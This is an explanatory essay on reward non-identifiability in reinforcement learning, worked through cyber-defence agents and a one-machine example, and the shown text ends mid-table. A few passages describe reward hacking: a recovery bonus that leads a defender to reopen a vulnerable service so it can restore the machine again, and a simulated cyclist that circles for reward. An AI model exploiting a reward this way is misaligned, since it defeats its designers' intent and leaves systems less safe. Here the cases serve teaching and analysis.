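# Reward non-identifiability and the training of defensive agents

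## Rewards, behaviour and the defender's problem

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program, called the agent, acts in an environment and receives a number after each action, and a learning algorithm adjusts the program to increase the total of these numbers. Someone has to write the rule that produces them, which is called the reward function. For an agent that defends a computer network, a designer might subtract a point for every step a machine spends under an attacker's control, and subtract more for the disruption of wiping and restoring a machine.

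Two designers who want the same defence can write different reward functions. For example, one deducts half a point for a restore and the other a full point. If the intended defence is optimal under both functions, even unlimited data on a perfect defender's behaviour can't show which one lies behind it. This is called non-identifiability. The choice of reward function still matters, because two functions that favour the same defence for one network and attacker may favour different ones when the network or attacker changes, and training may go better under one than the other.

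### The decision problem

Theorists state the puzzle using the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of a decision problem. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities, a reward function and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. At each step the agent picks an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives its reward. The probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action, which is the Markov property. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions in each state, and is the formal version of "behaviour".

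The discount factor sets the weight of later rewards: a reward that arrives k steps from now counts for γ^k of its face value. With γ = 0.9, a point lost ten steps ahead weighs about 0.35 of a point today, and a point lost at every step for ever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The value function V gives, for each state s, the discounted total reward that the agent can expect from there onward under a given policy:

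V(s) = the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, starting from s.

An optimal policy achieves the highest possible value from every state. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that an optimal agent typically needs only one action per state, and that its choice does not vary smoothly as the reward changes. Because such a policy is a list of discrete choices and a reward is a list of real numbers, a designer can often adjust the reward somewhat without changing any choice. This accounts for much of the difficulty of identifying a reward from behaviour.

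Forward reinforcement learning searches for a policy that does well under a given reward, while inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) searches for a reward that explains an observed policy. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives the example of driving, where an engineer records human drivers and tries to infer from their behaviour how much more a pedestrian matters than a stop sign, rather than setting the weights by hand. AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) relates IRL to the economic idea of revealed preferences, in which what people want is inferred from what they choose, with the difference that IRL deals with long sequences of decisions. In network defence, IRL would mean recording a skilled analyst at work and recovering the reward behind her decisions.

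### Agents that defend networks

In autonomous cyber defence, researchers call the defender the blue agent and the attacker the red agent. Some simulations add green agents, which imitate ordinary users. At each step the blue agent receives an observation of the network, usually a row of numbers that summarises alerts and the condition of each machine. It then chooses an action, such as scanning a machine, setting up a decoy or restoring a machine to a known good state. Because alerts are incomplete, the agent rarely observes the network's true state, which makes the problem a partially observable MDP.

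A cyber gym is a simulated computer network in which defence agents are trained and tested. Yawning Titan, from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, reduces a network to an abstract graph. PrimAITE, which also came out of British defence research, adds background user activity and more realistic attack techniques, according to *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (2025). The Technical Cooperation Programme (TTCP), a partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, organises the CAGE challenges, a series of public competitions that run on an Australian simulator, CybORG. TTCP's *CAGE Challenge 4* dates the first challenge to August 2021.

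*On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) describes the second challenge, CAGE 2, in which a blue agent defends a small factory network split into three subnets. The red agent starts with full control of one user machine and tries to reach the server that runs operations. At each step the blue agent picks one of 145 actions. These include "remove", which evicts an attacker who has not yet gained full control of a machine, and "restore", which works in every case but carries a penalty.

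Training needs a simulator because the agent learns by trial and error. The agent acts, the simulator computes the result and returns a new observation and a reward, and the learning algorithm periodically updates the agent based on the rewards so far. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, trained some of their agents for 2.5 million steps, or 25,000 simulated incidents of 100 steps each. No organisation would risk its live network on that much trial and error, and real attacks can't be scheduled. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, know of no defender in production whose response policy came from reinforcement learning. The automated responses that companies use follow fixed playbooks, and nearly all the evidence for learned defenders comes from simulators and small test networks.

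These agents are mostly small neural networks that have little in common with chatbots. Bates and colleagues used networks with two hidden layers of 64 units. According to *Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Lohn, Knack and colleagues, 2023), the winning entry in CAGE 2 had 20,938 adjustable parameters, compared with 8.2 million for the Go-playing program AlphaGo. There are exceptions, such as *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (Castro, Campbell and colleagues, 2025), which used language models as blue agents in CAGE 4. Speed is one obstacle to using language models this way. *Large Language Model Integration with Reinforcement Learning to Augment Decision-Making* (2025) reports that a comparatively small language model took about 3.7 seconds per answer on data-centre hardware, compared with milliseconds for a conventional agent.

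A designer also has to choose a threat model, which is a set of assumptions about what the attacker wants, knows and can do, and when it acts. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop of 25 specialists, stresses that the environment contains everything except the blue agent. The attacker is therefore part of the environment, and the threat model enters the MDP through the transition probabilities. CAGE 2 has three scripted attackers. B-line already knows the network and heads for the operational server in as few steps as possible. Meander has no map and tries to take over every machine in one subnet before moving to the next. Sleep does nothing. The network and the reward stay the same for all three, but each attacker creates a different decision problem, so a policy is optimal only against a given attacker.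 Real attackers also adapt to the defence. *SoK* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2026), a review of 66 papers on deep reinforcement learning in security, lists this as one of the ways the field strains the MDP's assumption of fixed probabilities.

In CAGE 2, the blue agent loses 0.1 points per step for each ordinary machine under the attacker's full control (except the first foothold, which the agent cannot remove), 1 point per step for each such server, 1 point for each restore, and 10 points whenever the attacker disrupts the operational server. The penalty for a restore therefore equals that for ten steps with a compromised ordinary machine, or one step with a compromised server. Bates and colleagues examined the similar reward that ships with Yawning Titan, called its values arbitrary and found no clear justification for them. That reward deducts 1 point for a restore. Of two simpler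 rewards they wrote for the same gym, one deducts 0.5 points and the other deducts nothing. CAGE 4 also deducts 1 point per restore, but Rice and colleagues found that the published reward tables omit this penalty.

Describing the goal in words does not settle the reward values either. Lohn and colleagues give the example of an instruction to keep malware off all systems, which an agent could satisfy by turning every system off. "Minimise compromise without too much disruption" is better, but the designer still needs a number for how much disruption is too much.

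### One machine, two states

A small invented example lets the reader check such claims by hand. A network has one machine, which is either Clean or Compromised. At each step, the defender sees the machine's state and either waits or restores the machine.

| State at the start of the step | Action | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Wait | Compromised with probability 0.5, otherwise Clean | 0 |
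| Clean | Restore | Compromised with probability 0.5, otherwise Clean | −c |
| Compromised | Wait | Compromised | −1 |
| Compromised | Restore | Clean | −1 − c |

The discount factor is 0.9, and c is the penalty for a restore. The third column contains the whole threat model. Whatever the defender does, the attacker compromises a clean machine with probability p = 0.5, never leaves on its own and never changes its methods. The intended policy is to restore the machine if and only if it is compromised.

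Under that policy the two values satisfy

V(Clean) = 0.9 × [0.5 × V(Clean) + 0.5 × V(Compromised)]

V(Compromised) = −1 − c + 0.9 × V(Clean).

The solution is V(Clean) = −4.66 and V(Compromised) = −5.69 for the designer who sets c = 0.5, and V(Clean) = −6.21 and V(Compromised) = −7.59 for the designer who sets c = 1.

A policy is optimal if departing from it for one step and then returning to it gains nothing in any state. Suppose the machine is compromised and the defender waits once before returning to the intended policy. With c = 0.5 the total is −1 + 0.9 × (−5.69) = −6.12, which is worse than −5.69. With c = 1 it is −7.83, which is worse than −7.59. On a clean machine, restoring has the same effect as waiting but reduces the reward by c, so waiting is better for both values of c. The intended policy is therefore the only optimal one for both designers. Their defenders would leave identical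 logs even though the values differ, because a log records actions but not values.

### An old question in control theory

The problem is older than reinforcement learning. Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, posed it for engineers as the task of finding all the performance criteria for which a given control law (their term for a policy) is optimal. He gave a full analysis for linear systems with one control variable and quadratic costs. Casti (1980), in *On the general inverse problem of optimal control theory*, worked out when two criteria lead to the same control law if the system's dynamics stay fixed, which is a more general form of the two designers' situation. Economists took up related questions in the 1970s. Cao and colleagues explain that economists wanted the actual reward because a description that merely fits people's present behaviour cannot be used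 to forecast what they will do once the rules change.

Russell (1998) brought the question to machine learning in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* and, according to Cao and colleagues, already observed there that the problem is ill-posed. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) characterised the set of all rewards for which a given policy is optimal, now usually known as the feasible reward set. They called the large size of this set "degeneracy" and addressed it by adding their own preferences, chiefly for rewards under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by a wide margin. They valued the reward as the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", but observed behaviour did not determine it uniquely.

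### Zero rewards and rescaled rewards

The simplest reward in the feasible set is zero everywhere. Every policy then earns zero, so every policy is optimal, including the intended one. In the one-machine example, a defender who never restores anything would tie with one who restores at the right moments. The same holds for any constant reward, because at a discount of 0.9, a reward of k per step adds up to 10k regardless of what the agent does. An IRL method that only has to find a reward consistent with the observed behaviour can return zero and be formally correct. Training an agent on that reward is useless because no action scores better than another.

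Rescaling is safer, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every value by that number and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Hicks and colleagues give a typical reward that includes −2 for a compromised host and −1 for a restore. If the −2 recurs at every step the host stays compromised, those two terms are twice the example's reward with c = 0.5, so they make the same policies optimal. The factor must be positive, because a factor of −1 makes the best policy the worst and a factor of 0 gives the all-zero reward.

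A difference of scale is only a difference of units, like pricing in pence instead of pounds. A designer can remove it by fixing the penalty for a compromised step at −1, as both designers in the example do. Their rewards still differ, because one sets c = 0.5 and the other sets c = 1. The penalty for a restore is half the penalty for a compromised step in the first reward and equal to it in the second, so neither reward is a multiple of the other, yet the same policy is optimal under both.

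## Which rewards make the same policy optimal

In the one-machine example, the two designers chose restore penalties of 0.5 and 1, but the intended policy stays optimal for any penalty from 0 to about 1.64. That range follows from a test that Ng and Russell derived in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Given a known network and policy, the test shows whether a proposed reward makes the policy optimal, using only linear algebra and without training an agent.

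### Ng and Russell's condition

Ng and Russell started with rewards that depend only on the current state. With N states, such a reward is a list R of N numbers. For each action a, the entry in row s and column s' of the transition matrix Pₐ is the probability of moving from s to s'. The names of the actions are arbitrary, so one can relabel them in each state so that the policy always picks action a₁. In the one-machine example, a₁ then means "wait if Clean, restore if Compromised", and a₂ means the reverse.

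The value of a state is its own reward plus the discounted value of wherever the policy leads next. In matrix form,

V = R + γP₁V, and therefore V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R,

where I is the identity matrix. The inverse exists whenever γ is below 1. It equals the sum I + γP₁ + γ²P₁² + …, which counts the discounted future visits to each state.

As before, only one-step departures need checking. Suppose the agent takes some other action a once in state s. It collects R(s) either way, since the reward doesn't depend on the action, so R(s) drops out of the comparison. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, reduces the proof to this step: the policy is optimal exactly when P₁V ≥ PₐV in every state. Substituting the formula for V gives Ng and Russell's condition:

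(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a.

The inequality has to hold in each row, that is, for each state. For the one-machine network with p = 0.5, the rows of P₁ are (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 0), and those of P₂ are (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1), with Clean listed first. Multiplying out leaves

Clean: 0 ≥ 0

Compromised: 0.69 × [R(Clean) − R(Compromised)] ≥ 0.

The intended policy is therefore optimal whenever the reward for a clean machine is at least as high as the reward for a compromised one. The row for Clean is empty because waiting and restoring lead to the same next states with the same probabilities, and a reward that depends only on the state can't include a penalty for restoring, so restoring a clean machine always ties with waiting.

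Each row of the condition compares a weighted sum of the entries of R with zero, so if R passes, every positive multiple of R also passes, and if two rewards pass, so does their sum. The rewards that pass therefore form a convex cone. For any policy, this cone contains every constant reward, so it has infinitely many members. It usually contains many other rewards too. Here it is half of the plane of all pairs R(Clean), R(Compromised). Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also impose a smallest and a largest permitted reward, which turns the cone into a bounded region with flat sides. This removes the very large rewards but still leaves infinitely many.

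### The range of restore penalties

The example's actual reward includes a penalty for the action, so the immediate rewards no longer cancel. The method stays the same: find the values under the intended policy, then check a one-step departure in each state. Write D for V(Clean) − V(Compromised), the advantage of having a clean machine, and leave p, the attacker's chance of compromising a clean machine, as a variable. The two value equations are

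V(Clean) = 0.9 × [V(Clean) − pD]

V(Compromised) = −1 − c + 0.9 × V(Clean).

Subtracting the lower equation from the upper one gives D = 1 + c − 0.9pD, so D = (1 + c)/(1 + 0.9p).

On a compromised machine, restoring yields −1 − c + 0.9 × V(Clean), and waiting once yields −1 + 0.9 × V(Compromised). Restoring is at least as good if 0.9D ≥ c. Inserting D and multiplying out gives 0.9(1 + c) ≥ c(1 + 0.9p), which simplifies to c ≤ 0.9/(0.1 + 0.9p). On a clean machine a restore only adds its cost, so waiting is at least as good if c ≥ 0. The intended policy is therefore optimal exactly when

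0 ≤ c ≤ 0.9/(0.1 + 0.9p).

At p = 0.5 the upper limit is 0.9/0.55, or about 1.64.

This limit is the expected discounted time the machine spends clean after a restore. The machine is clean at the next step, which counts for 0.9 after discounting, and from each step to the next it stays clean with probability 0.5. This gives 0.9 × (1 + 0.45 + 0.45² + …) = 1.64 steps. Each clean step saves one point, so a restore is worthwhile as long as its penalty is at most 1.64 points. If the penalty is higher, the best policy is to leave the machine compromised forever.

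At c = 0, an agent could wipe a healthy machine at every step and still be optimal, because needless restores don't reduce its reward. In a larger network, a needless restore takes a step the agent could have used elsewhere, which may make the restore suboptimal. When c is below 0, each restore adds reward, so the agent restores all the time.

The CAGE 2 penalties for a restore and for an ordinary compromised machine correspond to c = 10. In the one-machine network, a defender with that reward would never restore the machine. In CAGE 2, however, an attacker can move from an ordinary machine to the servers, and the larger losses there can make an early restore worthwhile. Whether a penalty is reasonable therefore depends on the surrounding network as well as on the machine.

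### Potential shaping

Raising c changes how the agent trades downtime against disruption, and the intended policy survives only up to a point. Other changes to a reward preserve the optimum in every network. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to construct them. The designer picks any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, called a potential, and adds the following term to the reward for every move from s to s':

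F(s, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

Their theorem is that the new reward has the same optimal policies as the old one, whatever the transition probabilities.

To prove it, follow any sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂, … and add up the extra terms with their discounts:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) in the next, and so on along the sequence. After T steps only γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. As T grows, γ^T shrinks to zero, which leaves −Φ(s₀). The agent doesn't control its starting state, so shaping lowers the value of state s by Φ(s) under every policy, and the ranking of policies, including which are optimal, can't change. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, work out the analogy with physics behind the name, in which the energy needed to move a weight against gravity depends only on where it starts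 and ends.

The proof also shows that near-optimal policies remain near-optimal, as Klassen (2016) points out in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides on the theorem. A policy whose value from some state falls 0.1 short of the best possible under the original reward also falls 0.1 short under the shaped one. This matters because training rarely reaches the exact optimum. The cancellation happens along every sequence of true network states, so the result also holds for a blue agent that sees only incomplete alerts, provided the simulator computes Φ from the true state.

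When simulated incidents stop after a fixed number of steps, the leftover term γ^T Φ(s_T) doesn't vanish. With γ = 0.99 and 100 steps, 37% of the final state's potential remains in the total, so the agent could gain by finishing in a state with a high potential. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2014) avoids this by requiring a potential of zero in every terminal state. Its main result extends the theorem to several learning agents with different rewards, which would include a blue agent training against a red agent that also learns. Shaping the players' rewards doesn't change the game's Nash equilibria, which are the combinations of policies in which no player can gain by changing only its own policy.

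For the one-machine example with c = 0.5, take Φ(Clean) = 1 and Φ(Compromised) = 0:

| Move | Action | Original reward | Added term | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean to Clean | Wait | 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Clean to Compromised | Wait | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Clean to Clean | Restore | −0.5 | −0.1 | −0.6 |
| Clean to Compromised | Restore | −0.5 | −1 | −1.5 |
| Compromised to Compromised | Wait | −1 | 0 | −1 |
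| Compromised to Clean | Restore | −1.5 | +0.9 | −0.6 |

V(Clean) falls by 1, from −4.66 to −5.66, and V(Compromised) stays at −5.69. The optimal policy and the permitted range of c are the same, although a reader who saw only the last column would probably describe a different goal, with a penalty for losing the machine and a reduced penalty for recovering it. Restoring a compromised machine now gives a higher immediate reward than waiting (−0.6 against −1). Under the original reward it gave a lower one (−1.5 against −1), and the benefit came only later. Such differences can affect how fast an agent learns, but not which policy is optimal.

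Adding a constant to every reward is a special case of shaping. If the potential Φ is the same in every state, shaping adds (γ − 1)Φ to each reward, so with γ = 0.9 and Φ = −10, each reward increases by 1.

### Added terms that can change the optimum

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If an added term F does not have the form γΦ(s') − Φ(s), then there are transition probabilities and an original reward for which adding F changes the optimal policy. Rescaling does not contradict this result, because the amount it adds depends on the original reward, whereas F is the same for every reward.

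Lu and colleagues reproduce the argument with three states. The agent starts in s₁ and can go to s₃ directly or by way of s₂, and it stays in s₃ for ever. Assume that F is zero for staying in s₃, which the designer can always arrange by subtracting a constant. The detour then earns more from F than the direct route by

Δ = F(s₁, s₂) + γF(s₂, s₃) − F(s₁, s₃).

If Δ were zero for every such detour, then F would equal γΦ(s') − Φ(s) with Φ(s) = −F(s, s₃), which is potential shaping. So any F that is not potential shaping has a detour for which Δ is not zero. Suppose the original reward is Δ/2 for the direct route and zero for everything else. If Δ is positive, the direct route is better by Δ/2 before the designer adds F, and the detour is better by Δ/2 afterwards. If Δ is negative, the detour is better before and the direct route is better afterwards.

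An even simpler example shows that adding a term that depends on the action can change the optimal policy. Suppose two actions have identical effects and the original reward favours the first by 1. Subtracting 2 from the reward for the first action makes the second optimal. Changing the restore penalty also adds a term that depends on the action, so potential shaping can't account for the range of c.

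The practical danger is that the agent will loop to collect the added reward again and again. Klassen quotes a case from Randløv and Alstrøm, who in 1998 trained a simulated cyclist to ride to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it learned to circle the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. In Klassen's simplified version, the agent moves along a row of positions. It loses 1 point on every move and gains 3 extra for a move towards the goal. A move forward and a move back therefore total +1, and the agent can repeat them without end. If the added reward instead comes from a potential that rises by 3 at each position towards the goal, the move back loses an extra 3 points and the pair totals −2, as it did before any reward was added.

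The same problem could arise with a network defender. Suppose the designer with c = 0.5 wants to encourage recovery and adds a bonus of 3 points each time the agent restores a compromised machine. The values under the intended policy become V(Clean) = 4.66 and V(Compromised) = 5.69, so a compromised machine is now worth more than a clean one. In the original network, the intended policy is still the only optimal one, because the defender has no way to let the attacker in. But suppose the defender gains a third action, reopening a vulnerable service, which carries no penalty and always leads to a compromise. Using it once is worth 0.9 × 5.69 = 5.12, more than the 4.66 from waiting. The best policy is then to reopen the service, restore the machine for the bonus, and repeat.

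Under potential shaping, this cycle gains nothing over staying clean. With Φ(Clean) = 1, losing the machine and recovering it adds −1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = −0.19 over two steps. Leaving it clean for two steps adds −0.1 + 0.9 × (−0.1), which is also −0.19. Jenner and colleagues generalize this comparison into a test, by analogy with the curl of a vector field. If the added term is potential shaping, its discounted total must be the same on any two two-step routes with the same start and end. The converse also holds if any two moves from the same state can each be followed by a move to a shared next state, as in the one-machine network. A term that passes the test for all pairs of routes must then be potential shaping. The recovery bonus fails the test because it adds 2.7 to one route and nothing to the other.

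The converse assumes that the designer knows nothing about the transitions, but a designer usually knows a good deal about them, such as that waiting never cleans a compromised machine. Jenner and colleagues account for this by giving the designer a list of the possible moves, without their probabilities. They prove that shaping with a bounded potential is still the only added term that is safe for every original reward, provided that whenever a state can lead to two different next states, the list allows one action to reach one of them and a different action to reach the other. The one-machine network meets this condition, so knowing which moves are possible there, but not how likely the attacker is to succeed, gives the designer no further freedom in choosing the added term.

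### Equivalent rewards in one fixed environment

When the designer does know the probabilities, the set of interchangeable rewards becomes far larger. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, described it exactly. Take an original reward R₁ and fixed transition probabilities. Another reward R₂ has the same set of optimal policies if and only if there is some function Ψ of the state such that, for every state s and action a,

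the expected value of R₂(s, a, s') + γΨ(s') is at most Ψ(s),

with equality exactly when a is an optimal action under R₁. They call the change from R₁ to R₂ an optimality-preserving transformation.

Every state has at least one optimal action, so Ψ(s) equals the maximum of the left-hand side over all actions. This is the Bellman optimality equation for R₂, which only the optimal value function satisfies, so Ψ is the optimal value function for R₂. The actions that reach equality are therefore optimal under R₂, and by assumption they are also the optimal actions under R₁. Conversely, if R₂ has the same optimal policies as R₁, setting Ψ to the optimal value function for R₂ satisfies the condition.

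This condition gives the designer a lot of freedom. She can choose any values Ψ for the states, set the expected reward of each intended action to Ψ(s) minus the discounted expected value of the next state, and give every other action any lower amount. The simplest choice is Ψ = 0. In the one-machine example, the agent could then receive 0 for waiting on a clean machine or restoring a compromised one, −1 for a needless restore, and −100 for neglecting a compromise. This reward measures only the agent's agreement with a policy that someone already had to know, and contains no trade-off between downtime and disruption.

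Only expected rewards matter here, so the reward for an action can also vary with the next state without changing the optimal policy, as long as its average stays the same. For example, waiting on a clean machine could earn 10 points if the machine stays clean and lose 10 if the attacker gets in. At p = 0.5 these average to zero, as in the original reward, so the optimal policy is the same. Skalse and colleagues call this S'-redistribution. The average depends on p, so the equivalence generally fails if the attacker's success rate changes.

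Counting free numbers shows how much larger the set is. The one-machine network has six possible moves, so a reward that depends on the state, action and next state consists of six numbers. Rescaling and potential shaping provide three adjustable quantities: the scale, Φ(Clean) and Φ(Compromised). In the fixed environment with p = 0.5, all six numbers can vary independently, subject to two inequalities. If r stands for the expected reward of an action in a state, the earlier one-step checks become

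r(Clean, wait) > r(Clean, restore)

0.9 × r(Clean, wait) + 0.55 × r(Compromised, restore) > 1.45 × r(Compromised, wait).

The 3-point recovery bonus satisfies both, even though it is not potential shaping and creates a profitable loop once the defender can reopen the service.

The inequalities are strict because Skalse and colleagues require the two rewards to have exactly the same optimal policies. Ng and Russell require only that the intended policy be one of the optimal ones. Rewards on the boundary, such as c = 0 or the all-zero reward, therefore meet Ng and Russell's condition but not the stricter one. The stricter condition is more useful to a designer because an agent trained on a boundary reward may learn an equally optimal policy that she never intended.

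Skalse and colleagues argue that ambiguity is harmless when every reward that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use. Any reward that meets their condition is enough to compute an optimal policy for the same network and attacker. Data from an expert whose mistakes reveal how much each action matters would narrow the set of possible rewards. That extra information isn't needed for this purpose, but it becomes valuable when the reward will be used in a different environment.

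Amin and Singh distinguish two kinds of ambiguity. Two rewards are representationally unidentifiable if they produce the same optimal policies in every environment, and experimentally unidentifiable if they only happen to fit the same observed behaviour. Amin and Singh prove that, when rewards depend only on the state, representational unidentifiability arises exactly when one reward can be turned into the other by multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant. They regard this ambiguity as superficial because rewards such as (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) express the same incentives.

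An experiment could test the disagreement between the designers with c = 0.5 and c = 1, because no combination of rescaling and potential shaping can turn one reward into the other. Waiting on a clean machine scores 0 under both rewards, whether or not the attacker gets in, so Φ must be zero in both states. A compromised step scores −1 under both, so with Φ at zero the scale must be 1, and the restore penalties still differ. The two designers agree about the best defence only because of how this network and this attacker behave. If the attacker succeeded often enough, their best defences would differ.

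## What each kind of behavioural data can reveal

An observer can tell the two designers' rewards apart without changing the attacker, provided the defender sometimes makes mistakes. On a clean machine, waiting is better than restoring by exactly c, so a perfect defender always waits, whether c is 0.5 or 1. Suppose the defender makes mistakes less often when they lose more reward. Under a standard rule for such mistakes, it needlessly restores a clean machine 38% of the time if c = 0.5 and 27% of the time if c = 1, so an observer with a long enough log could tell which designer wrote the reward.

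### Models of an imperfect expert

These percentages depend on a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how an agent's actions follow from its reward. The simplest is perfect optimality. The two other standard models use the softmax rule, in which the probability of action a in state s is proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/λ). Q(s, a) is the discounted total the agent expects from taking a in s, and λ is the temperature. The agent nearly always picks the best action when λ is close to zero, and its choices approach pure chance as λ grows. At λ = 1 and c = 0.5, the odds that the agent waits on a clean machine are e^0.5, or about 1.65 to 1, so it waits 62% of the time and restores 38% of the time.

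The two models differ in how the agent computes Q, as Skalse and Abate (2024) explain in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A Boltzmann-rational agent assumes that it will act perfectly from the next step on. A maximal causal entropy (MCE) agent maximises its reward plus λ times the entropy of its choices, which measures how random they are, so it prefers plans that leave room for later randomness. In their example, a traveller can take a direct train or a route with connections that is slightly faster unless she misses a connection. She might choose the connections if she acts perfectly, but the direct train if she is prone to mistakes.

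Randomness in a log may come from information that only the agent has, rather than from mistakes. In economists' dynamic discrete choice models, the agent always picks the best action, but the reward for each action includes a random amount that only the agent sees. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that if these amounts follow a particular distribution, the model predicts the same behaviour as the MCE model. Records of states and actions therefore can't show whether an analyst who leaves one compromised machine in ten alone is careless or knows something about those machines that isn't in the log.

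### The rewards that fit a noisy policy

Cao and colleagues worked out exactly which rewards fit an MCE policy. They write the reward as f(s, a) and assume the observer knows γ, λ, the transition probabilities and the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state. The observer can estimate π by counting the agent's actions in each state, because a noisy agent tries every action in every state it keeps returning to.

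For an MCE agent, the softmax rule takes the form

π(a|s) = exp[(Q(s, a) − V(s))/λ], where Q(s, a) = f(s, a) + γE[V(s')].

E[V(s')] is the expected value of the next state, and V(s) equals λ log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/λ), summed over the actions. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) − γE[V(s')] + V(s).

Any reward that produces the policy must have this form. Their Theorem 1 adds that V can be anything. For every function v of the state, the reward

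f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) − γE[v(s')] + v(s)

produces the policy π and has v as its value function.

To check this, we can add γE[v(s')] to both sides. If v is the value function, then Q(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s), and λ log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/λ) equals v(s) + λ log Σ π(a|s). The probabilities sum to 1, so the last term is zero and v satisfies the equation for the value function. That equation has only one solution, because changing the next states' values by at most δ changes the result by at most γδ. Substituting Q and v into the softmax rule then gives π.

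Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, the reward has nk unknowns. The action probabilities in each state sum to 1, so they supply k − 1 independent equations per state, or n(k − 1) in total. This leaves n free numbers, which are the values v(s). CAGE 2 has 145 actions, so an observer who could see the network's true state and watch for long enough would get 144 equations for every 145 unknowns, though a perfect expert's behaviour would supply none of these equations.

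Suppose the defender in the one-machine network takes the intended action 90% of the time, and λ = 1. Two choices of v give the following rewards:

| State | Action | Frequency | Reward if v = 0 in both states | Reward if v(Clean) = 10 and v(Compromised) = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Wait | 90% | −0.1 | 5.4 |
| Clean | Restore | 10% | −2.3 | 3.2 |
| Compromised | Wait | 10% | −2.3 | −2.3 |
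| Compromised | Restore | 90% | −0.1 | −9.1 |

With v = 0, the rewards are the logarithms of the frequencies. Both states are worth the same, so the defender has no reason to look ahead. Cao and colleagues point out that many IRL methods based on maximum entropy tacitly assume this kind of short-sighted expert. With the other choice of v, the immediate reward is −9.1 for restoring a compromised machine and −2.3 for leaving it. But restoring also leads to a clean machine, which is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the totals are again −0.1 and −2.3 and the policy is identical. Someone who looked only at the immediate rewards would conclude that the first defender prefers to restore compromised machines and the second prefers to leave them. We can infer from the frequencies that restoring is better by 2.2 points overall, but not how much of that difference comes from the immediate reward.

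The two rewards differ by potential shaping with Φ = −v, averaged over the next state. A noisy expert's behaviour therefore rules out most of the rewards that a perfect expert's behaviour leaves possible, but not those that differ from the true reward only by shaping. If the observer knows λ, the noisy behaviour also determines the reward's scale, because doubling every reward would make the expert's choices more consistent.

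Cao and colleagues proved this for finitely many states and actions. Kang's version allows continuous states, and *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) allows both states and actions to be continuous, for tasks with a fixed number of steps. The data still determine the reward only up to potential shaping and changes to the reward for events that never occur. Finer network measurements, such as exact traffic volumes, would not remove this ambiguity.

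More data improves the estimate of whatever the behaviour can identify. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour consider rewards that are weighted sums of known features, such as the number of compromised machines and the number of restores. The squared error in the weights falls roughly as 1/n for n recorded incidents, ignoring combinations of weights that don't affect behaviour. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also gives finite-data guarantees, but for a single reward that a least-squares rule selects from the many that fit the behaviour.

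### Incidents with a known end

Simulated incidents usually stop after a fixed number of steps, which can remove the remaining ambiguity. In the last step, no future rewards remain, so action frequencies depend only on immediate ones. Restoring a compromised machine then reduces the reward by c and brings no benefit, so a defender who knows that the incident is ending will usually leave the machine alone. One step earlier, restoring also gives the defender one clean step. Comparing the action frequencies in the two steps reveals the value of that clean step, which determines all four rewards in the example up to a shared constant.

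Cao and colleagues prove a general version under four conditions. The agent must be able to reach every state in the same number of steps, and its actions must vary enough in how long they keep it in each state. The observer must know any reward given after the last step, and the reward function must stay the same throughout the incident. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour let the reward change from step to step, so shaping remains possible in their result. The method has limited use for live networks, where an analyst's work has no fixed end. Recording the same expert in two sufficiently different environments can also determine the reward up to a constant.

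### A catalogue of data sources

A designer could show an expert two records of simulated incidents and ask which went better, instead of watching her work. Skalse and colleagues compare this with other sources of data by treating each source as a function that turns a reward into observations. If two rewards produce the same observations, even unlimited data from that source can't separate them. One source is at least as informative as another if it separates every pair of rewards that the other separates. The catalogue below assumes a fixed environment and a known temperature. A trajectory is a complete record of states and actions, and a fragment is any finite part of one.

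| Unlimited data | Changes to the reward that leave the data the same |
|---|---|
| A perfect expert's optimal actions in every state | Any change that keeps the same optimal actions |
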